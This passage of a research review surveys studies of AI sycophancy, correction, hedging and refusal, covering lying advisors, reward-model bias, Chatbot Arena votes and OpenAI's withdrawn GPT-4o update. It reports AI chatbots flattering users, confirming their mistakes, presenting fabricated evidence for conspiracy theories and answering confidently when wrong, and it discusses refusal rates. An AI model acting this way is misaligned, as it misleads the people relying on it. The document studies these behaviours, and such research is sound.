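Users also respond differently to an assistant that opposes them than to one that merely declines to take their side. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people and three kinds of chatbot. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it, which was significantly lower than for either of the others. Tone may have contributed, because participants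 described the balanced and reinforcing chatbots as friendly but did not usually describe the opposing one that way.

People in that experiment trusted balanced responses at least as much as ones that agreed with them, but most participants in the choice study preferred the assistant that agreed with them. These results are compatible because people can trust a balanced source but enjoy talking to it less. The topics also differed, and someone describing a personal problem may want support more than someone debating a public issue. A company could therefore conclude that users want agreement if it measured only preference, or that balance has no downside if it measured only trust.

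People tend to give lower ratings to an assistant that opposes their opinions or condemns their behavior, especially if it does so coldly. Researchers have mostly not tested whether people would also give lower ratings to one that politely corrected a wrong date or a bug in their code. Of these experiments, only Carro's used questions with correct answers, and there the assistant that was free to correct people did better.

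An experiment could show whether users object to the tone of a correction or to disagreement they can't yet verify. Participants would answer checkable questions and then receive a blunt correction, a polite correction with the same content, or agreement. They would rate the assistant before and after learning the correct answer. If polite corrections scored as well as agreement from the start, the problem would be tone. If both kinds of correction scored badly at first and recovered once participants saw the answer, the problem would be that they couldn't yet verify the correction. The assistant should also confirm correct answers, because people have no reason to value disagreement from an assistant that disagrees with everyone.

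## Whether users accept a correction and end up more accurate

People tend to give lower ratings to an assistant that disagrees with them, but they can dislike a correction and still act on it. They can also accept a wrong correction. Answer-first experiments can show whether corrections make people more accurate, because they record what people believed before the AI replied.

### How often people give way

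Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. In the first experiment, participants got about half right.

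The 123 undergraduates in that experiment then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with another, and never with the third. It agreed with the participant on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two. After each conversation, participants could change their answer and then learned which one was correct. On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

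The table shows how often people adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with them.

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half of the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The rise from 35% to 61% may reflect participants' uncertainty about the fifth question rather than forgiveness of the bad advisor. They had been 91% confident, on average, in their answers to the first four questions but only 21% confident on the fifth, which the researchers had chosen because people were unsure of it. The researchers estimated that people that unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. The actual rate was significantly higher, even though participants knew that the advisor had been wrong four times in a row. Afterwards they rated its reliability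 at only 2.5 out of 7, and considered honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely explanations for its wrong answers.

People learned from the advisor's record. The gap between the always-right and always-wrong advisors grew from 24 points on the first question to 60 on the fourth. But a good record made people more willing to accept any correction, including a false one. When the advisor that had always been right argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, 96% of participants adopted it. Across all three groups, accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

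Without feedback, people did not learn from the advisor's record. In the second experiment, 128 undergraduates had the same conversations but never found out which answers were correct. On the fifth question, they deferred to the always-right advisor 90% of the time and to the always-wrong one 89% of the time.

The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The last question was a harder test because the participant had already answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. These are the results for the 203 undergraduates who had conversations with the advisor.

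| Gave up a correct answer on the last question | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor had always been right | 67% | 38% |
| Advisor had always been wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant. Feedback protected people from the bad advisor, but two thirds of those who had seen the good advisor be right four times then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of because the advisor disagreed.

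In the last experiment, people trusted an AI more than a person from the start. The 263 people making decisions were not told whether their advisor was GPT-5 or another participant, though nearly everyone who had the AI guessed correctly. On the first question, they deferred to the AI in 83% of disagreements and to a person in 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up through good advice.

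### Whether people can tell a true correction from a false one

The effect of a true argument is easiest to isolate on the first question, before the advisor has a track record. On that question in the first experiment, the advisor persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it was arguing for the truth and 61% when it was not, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the second, the figures were 88% and 54%. Across all four experiments, people had some ability to tell the AI's true corrections from its false ones on the first question, but they still accepted 60% of the false ones, compared with 82% of the true ones.

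More confident people were better at defending a right answer and only slightly worse at abandoning a wrong one. Jones and colleagues estimated from the first and last questions that people who had been right with 50% confidence gave up their answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had been right with 90% confidence. For people who had been wrong, the estimates were 83% and 77%. Confidence was still a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

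Hearing the argument also mattered. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, and they were no more likely to accept that answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

The participants had no money at stake, and the model produced arguments for whatever answer it had been given. An assistant that is simply mistaken may produce different arguments from one instructed to defend a false answer.

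### A chatbot that mostly takes the user's side

Ordinary chatbots seldom oppose people as firmly as that advisor did. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether talking to a mostly agreeable chatbot makes people's decisions more extreme. Each of their 1,510 participants in the United States completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, or deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either made their final decision immediately or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and in half of the chats it had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

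To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed considerations for and against each choice and had another AI model mark which ones came up. For example, when people chose how much paid work to do, the good hourly wage was a reason to do more and boredom was a reason to do less. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's leaning.

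| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that favored the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the decisions of people leaning opposite ways (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favored people's side but still moved them away from their first leaning and narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The more sycophantic version neither widened the gap nor significantly narrowed it. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

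Moving toward the other side makes people more accurate only if their first leaning was too extreme. On the tasks that had a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without it. The more sycophantic version made people more certain of their decisions and reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis.

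Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot helped by mentioning considerations people had overlooked. Someone who leans toward an option has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so the 38% of considerations on the other side may influence them more. Extra time to think does not seem to explain the result, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer.

These participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were slightly less likely to ask for the same chatbot again when their choice could affect a later conversation, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

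The experiment shows that people can become more accurate without being told they are wrong. It provides less evidence about direct correction, because the chatbot agreed with users more than it disagreed in each of the 30 tasks.

### When the assistant confirms a mistake

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophancy did much more harm. In this experiment, 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, and the students had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

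Both chatbots were based on GPT-4.1. A separate AI model, given the solutions, identified what the student had misunderstood and passed this to whichever chatbot was answering. The sycophantic chatbot was told to support the student's ideas anyway. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

The researchers scored each repaired program on new data with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not distinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots was significant.

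Students also rated their belief in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their mistaken beliefs moved significantly toward the truth only with the less sycophantic chatbot. However, the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. The corrections seem to have changed how sure students were more than whether they judged a statement true or false.

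Students brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on each about equally often. But Bo and colleagues classed 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot as overreliance, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one. Part of this gap arises because an interaction counted as overreliance only if the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea and the student then acted on it, and the less sycophantic chatbot rarely confirmed mistaken ideas.

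When the researchers asked about differences between the chatbots, only seven of the 24 students described a difference in how readily the chatbots agreed with them. Twelve reported no differences, and five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. The students rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it bad questions.

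Users did not always accept a correct reply. One student believed that a program was not overfitting (matching its training data too closely to work well on new data). When the less sycophantic chatbot said that it was, the student ignored the advice, did not fix the problem, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

Sycophancy probably did more harm in the programming study than in the decision tasks because the chatbot left out alternatives to the user's view. The ordinary chatbot in the study by Conlon and Schwardmann favored the user's side but still mentioned the other. The sycophantic chatbot in the programming study confirmed a wrong diagnosis, and students spent their limited time acting on it. The comparison also favored correction because the less sycophantic chatbot had indirect access to the solutions, whereas an ordinary assistant would sometimes correct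 a student who was right.

Users can also limit the harm by asking open questions, which contain no opinion for a sycophantic chatbot to agree with. In earlier trials by Bo and colleagues, the two chatbots behaved alike when people asked what was wrong with the code, so the researchers told students to start from their own hypotheses.

### Evidence and contradiction in conspiracy beliefs

Correcting people who believe a conspiracy theory is a harder test, since many have already heard that they are wrong. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 adults in the United States to find out why conversations with AI had substantially reduced such beliefs in their 2024 study. Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model summarized the theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was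 true from 0 to 100, with an average of about 81. They rated the statement again after a conversation with the AI.

The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 |
| First | Gave facts without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
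| First | Kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Argued after participants learned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Argued in what participants were told was a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second | Argued against the theory with evidence | 14.6 |
| Second | Sent one message tailored to the participant | 11.8 |
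| Second | Talked about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that made a clear difference, reducing the effect by about two thirds. Without them, the AI still told people that their theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy than the standard version did, but these were a poor substitute for evidence. A friendlier tone may improve how people rate a correction, but this result gives little reason to think that tone alone would make them believe it.

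The other changes may still have had moderate effects, because the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. Of the people who had considered their theory more likely true than false, only 16.5% considered it more likely false after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23.1% did in the second.

The correction worked even among people who trusted AI less than average. In data that included the 2024 study, belief fell 10.7 points more than in the control group among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average.

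Both experiments measured belief immediately after the conversation, so they don't show how long the change lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) offers some evidence on this. It tested theories that appeared just after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, when there was still little evidence against them. The AI was still quite effective, so a correction may not need a large body of established facts. Participants were also asked about later events, including the second attempt on Trump two months after the first. The researchers report that the initial change persisted to some extent and that weaker belief in the Kirk theories was linked to weaker conspiracy beliefs afterwards. That link comes from a statistical model of how one belief influences another, which is weaker evidence than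 a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

### The same method in the service of falsehood

If evidence persuades people, invented evidence may too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the AI argued either for or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

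In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when arguing against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. One participant was 49% confident that the government controls people's behavior with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. The standard version presented fabricated evidence for the theory, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

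Participants rated the AI that misled them by promoting the theory more favorably than the AI that argued against it. They found its arguments stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also increased more after talking to it. The average change in belief was about the same size in both directions, but very large changes, of at least 40 points, were more common with the AI that argued against the theory (16% of participants, compared with 7%).

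The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and had the false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. These corrections worked well, but people had held the new beliefs for only a few minutes, and they knew that the AI had deceived them.

When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief in the theories it promoted by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than without the instruction. When it argued against the theories, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about the same as without the instruction. Only about 6% of the claims in the conversations promoting a theory were false, yet those conversations still raised belief in theories that were mostly false, so a selection of true facts can also mislead people.

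### When accepting a correction is overreliance

When a user and an AI disagree on a question with two possible answers, accepting the AI's answer is a benefit if the AI is right and overreliance if the user was. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, then over many disagreements:

change in user's accuracy = *q* × share of right corrections accepted − (1 − *q*) × share of wrong corrections accepted

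Jones and colleagues found that, on the first question, people accepted 82% of right corrections and 60% of wrong ones. At those rates, corrections make people more accurate if the AI is right in more than 42% of disagreements (0.60 ÷ (0.82 + 0.60)).

The value of *q* depends on the user as well as the AI. Suppose an AI answers 90% of such questions correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. The AI is right in a disagreement when it answers correctly and the user does not, so:

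*q* = 0.9 × (1 − *u*) ÷ [0.9 × (1 − *u*) + 0.1 × *u*]

Here *u* is the user's own accuracy. The table combines the two formulas.

| User's own accuracy | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Change in correct answers per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | +68 |
| 70% | 79% | +53 |
| 90% | 50% | +11 |
| 95% | 32% | −14 |

The same willingness to accept corrections greatly helps a beginner but harms a specialist. For the beginner, who has 50% accuracy, underreliance is the more common error. In 100 disagreements, the beginner rejects about 16 corrections that are right and accepts six that are wrong.

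In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced," so a real specialist might still be better at spotting false corrections than the example above assumes. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. For each standard deviation increase in this trait, the AI persuaded people about four percentage points less often.

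A user usually does not know *q*. A convincing argument is weak evidence about *q*, because the AI that promoted conspiracy theories also presented what looked like facts. Checking one or two specific claims in the correction is more informative. A student told that a program is overfitting can compare its scores on old and new data before changing the code, and someone corrected about a date can look it up. If the claim cannot be checked and the user has good grounds for their own answer, the disagreement is a reason to be less sure of that answer but not enough to abandon it.

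## Ratings data and deployed systems

Participants in these experiments judged answers that researchers had written or arranged. AI companies collect far more judgments, from paid raters, visitors to comparison sites and their own users, and train new models on many of them. If these people mildly dislike hedging, their judgments could change how an assistant talks to all its users.

### How raters' choices shape an assistant

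Training on human preferences usually starts with pairs of answers. Raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each answer a score, so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to link scores to choices:

chance that raters pick answer A over answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

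In the last step, the assistant generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, so they can't correct the reward model if it scores hedged answers inaccurately.

This last step can magnify a small preference. Suppose raters see the same answer with and without a hedge and pick the plain version 55% of the time. By the formula, the plain version's score is then 0.2 higher. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its earlier behavior. In theory, the best result the training can reach is then:

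odds of a plain answer after training = odds before × e^(score advantage ÷ strength of the penalty)

The raters preferred the hedged version in 45% of cases. If the assistant hedged half of its answers before training and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the odds of a plain answer rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the assistant ends up hedging only 12% of the time. With a penalty half as strong, it would hedge less than 2% of the time. Real training uses many signals and stops short of this ideal, but it still pushes the assistant toward the higher-scoring style instead of the mix of styles that raters chose.

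### Whether raters dislike hedges or bad answers

Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bias in models from 2023 and earlier. They compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from before and after training on human feedback, using prompts that mostly asked the models to say how certain they were. The versions from before this training produced more hedges than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain," and the versions from after it did the opposite.

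The researchers then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to raters picking the plain reply more than 99% of the time.

Raters' actual choices were much less lopsided. Zhou and colleagues examined four sets of comparisons used to train that reward model, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than hedged ones, so plain texts won about 52% of the time if the 9% is a relative difference, or about 55% if it is a gap in percentage points. Raters also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, but they chose emphatic texts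 8% more often than hedged ones. The preference for emphatic over hedged texts may explain why the trained models became emphatic when asked how certain they were, since a plain statement would not have followed the instruction.

The reward model seems to have turned a slight preference into a strong one, although the two results are not directly comparable. The test used short replies with little more than the hedge and an answer, while a hedge in the rated texts could be one word in a long passage.

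The raters may have marked hedged answers down for being worse answers rather than for the hedging. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones. If raters ignored the wording but picked the right answer three times out of four when the other was wrong, plain answers would still beat hedged ones 56% of the time at those error rates. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap, and their comparison did not hold accuracy constant.

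Raters also lose nothing by picking a confident but false answer, so any dislike they show for hedged answers is weak evidence that people who rely on an answer would rather not know it is doubtful.

### Reward models that penalize hedged right answers

A reward model can become biased against hedges even if its raters were not. If hedges appear more often in bad answers, the model may learn to give hedged answers lower scores even when they are good. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving five reward models the same answers in two wordings, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", on four sets of questions that included mathematics and general knowledge.

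A good reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one, whether or not the right one is hedged. When both answers are wrong, it should score the hedged one higher. The table shows how far the five models fell short and how they did after the researchers' fix. The last two columns are simple averages over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged | Same, after repair | Hedged wrong answer scored above the same answer unhedged | Same, after repair |
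|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 13% | 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 26% | 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 5% | 60% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper gives this as 22.6%, but the per-model figures are in points and average to the same number.) Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 46% of the time.

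The OpenAssistant model, the one Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy. It had little to lose, because it did no better than chance on the mathematics questions even without hedges, so its smaller loss doesn't mean it treats hedges more fairly. The newer models are much more accurate at judging answers, and they are still biased against hedges.

The repair works on the numbers that a reward model computes internally before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between these numbers for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, which gave them a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from every answer:

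repaired activity = original activity − (original activity · *p*) × *p*

Here *p* is the hedging direction, scaled to length one, and the dot means the dot product. The repair needs no retraining and only a modest number of examples.

The repair stopped the models from penalizing hedges and also made their preferences depend more on whether they could identify the right answer. Before the repair, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of a right answer higher 98% of the time when it could identify the right answer, and 94% when it could not. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%, so it tended to favor a plain answer when it could recognize that the answer was right and a hedged one when it could not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

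Fein and colleagues did not train an assistant with the repaired models, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an assistant would hedge more, or hedge in the right places. A reward model's uncertainty about an answer may also be a poor guide to whether the assistant should be uncertain.

The same method failed for agreement with users. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favored the wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of these questions. Removing a direction for agreement made the models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were wrong, but it also made them less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right, or caused other losses. A developer may therefore find it easier to stop a reward model from penalizing "I'm not sure" than from penalizing "you are mistaken."

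Deployed chatbots have shown the style that such scores would encourage. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The test can't show how much of this came from raters' preferences and how much from other parts of training.

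### Votes against declining to answer

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, write a request, read answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request. A program trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers labeled the rest, and in testing it matched the hand labels about 88% of the time.

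Pasch separated refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for "technical" reasons, where the model lacked the information or ability to answer. Within each group, Pasch also separated outright refusals from responses that stated a concern or limitation and then answered anyway.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Stated a technical limitation, then answered | 30% | 39% | 31% |
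| Declined for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Stated an ethical concern, then answered | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Declined on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters disliked ethical refusals most, choosing them over an ordinary answer 4% of the time, compared with 13% for technical refusals. Combining the two would therefore overstate how much people dislike an assistant that doesn't have the answer.

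Even the technical category covers more than admissions of not knowing. One of Pasch's examples is a model that could not give the current price of gold because it had no live data. A voter may resent the missing feature more than the admission. Answers that stated a technical limitation and then answered anyway are closer to hedges. One example guessed a football lineup after saying that nobody can predict it for sure. Answers of this kind lost more often than they won, but did far better than technical refusals.

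The effect is in the same direction as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where people were less satisfied with abstentions than with fabricated answers. But we can't tell from the votes whether the winning answer was true. If one model declined to give the gold price and the other invented one, a voter who didn't check would have good reason to prefer the second. Answers that stated a limitation could also have lost votes because they were weaker, and the same could be true in the rater data.

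The votes matter to developers because they determine a model's place in a public ranking. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, described a way to adjust the ranking for an answer's length and its number of headings and lists, so that a model gains less from presentation alone. The adjustment does not cover hedges or abstentions, so a developer could still gain votes by having a model guess.

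A vote also doesn't show whether people stop using an assistant after it refuses a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this from logs of conversations with 15 models. Because these models generate text partly at random, the same model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one from another user. Comparing such users is close to an experiment if nothing else about the requests explains both the refusal and what the user did next.

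In seven of 13 well-measured cases, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six cases showed no clear effect. A moderation program had rated the requests as at least slightly risky, so the results mostly concern safety refusals and are weak evidence of how users respond to "I don't know."

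Continued use can also be hard to interpret in the logs. In one case, refusals appeared to increase the number of further messages, though not significantly, and Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request. But a satisfied user may leave as soon as the question is answered.

Kireyev suggests applying the method to hedging. That would improve on votes because it would compare users who had asked nearly the same thing. But when a model hedges in one conversation and not in another, the rest of the answer may differ too, so researchers would still have to check its accuracy.

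### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

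A thumbs-down is useful because, as OpenAI notes, it usually means something went wrong. But users can also give one because the assistant correctly told them they were mistaken. If enough users do this, a model trained on these ratings learns to stop correcting them.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results looked good, as did those of most automated tests, but none of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy yet. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call."

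The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including further user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback helped both cause and reveal the problem. Users who rate one pleasant answer may be judging something different from users who complain about a model's general behavior.

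OpenAI's account is the clearest example in this report of a company linking users' approval to a less candid assistant, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, published no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. It also reported that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

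OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to value candor after seeing its results. It might not help with personal advice, where Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by a sycophantic assistant as the weeks went on. In its fuller account, OpenAI also promised to block a release over problems such as sycophancy, deception or false answers, even when users' ratings were good.

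### Users of an assistant that says "I don't know"

AVA, a research assistant for people who work on public policy and international development, is designed to abstain from answering when support is too weak. It draws its answers from a library of World Bank reports and links each claim to a page. Before an answer appears, a checking model estimates how many of the answer's claims the reports support and whether the sources agree. When AVA abstains, it replies that it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask the question.

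In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied AVA's use in 116 countries between May and August 2025 and interviewed 20 users. Most of the researchers work at the World Bank, which supplied the reports, but over 95% of the registered participants worked elsewhere.

Most interviewees welcomed the abstentions, and several took them as a sign of honesty. One said AVA "does not fabricate" and considered it credible for that reason. Another called "I don't know" half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Some took an abstention as a cue to rephrase the question and try again.

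These comments are more favorable than the results of the abstention experiments, in which declining to answer some questions did not make people trust the other answers more. AVA's users could check its answers by clicking on a claim to see the passage behind it, and 17 of the 20 gave this feature the highest rating for usefulness. An abstention is more convincing from a system whose answers prove accurate when checked, as the research on human advisers would predict. AVA's users also had professional reasons to avoid false claims, and many already trusted the World Bank's reports. The interviews can't separate the effect of the abstentions from these other sources of trust.

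Others saw abstention as a failing. One user did not want "no answer" to be an option and said that if AVA kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another had praised AVA's accurate information and references but found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?" instead. A third suggested that AVA offer to narrow the search by year, place or government agency. These users wanted help with the next step, and only some of them objected to AVA saying it didn't know.

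The user who had praised AVA for not fabricating also suggested a softer wording, "I am still learning about this." AVA had abstained because the reports did not support an answer. The softer wording might be more pleasant to read, but it explains the abstention less accurately and implies that the answer will come if the user waits.

How often a system abstains probably matters as much as how it abstains. AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of queries when its library held about 50 reports. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, the rate fell below 10% and stayed there. By expanding the library, the developers reduced the number of disappointed users without lowering AVA's standard of evidence.

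Of the 118 users who completed a final survey, 82% agreed that AVA's answers were accurate and trustworthy, and 89% would recommend it. Only 27% of all users returned for a second session, though Karnatak and colleagues consider this normal or better for such software. People who had given up on AVA were probably less likely to answer the survey or agree to an interview, so the survey and interviews may underrepresent users who disliked being told "I don't know." The return rate includes these users, but people also leave because they have finished a task or no longer need World Bank reports.
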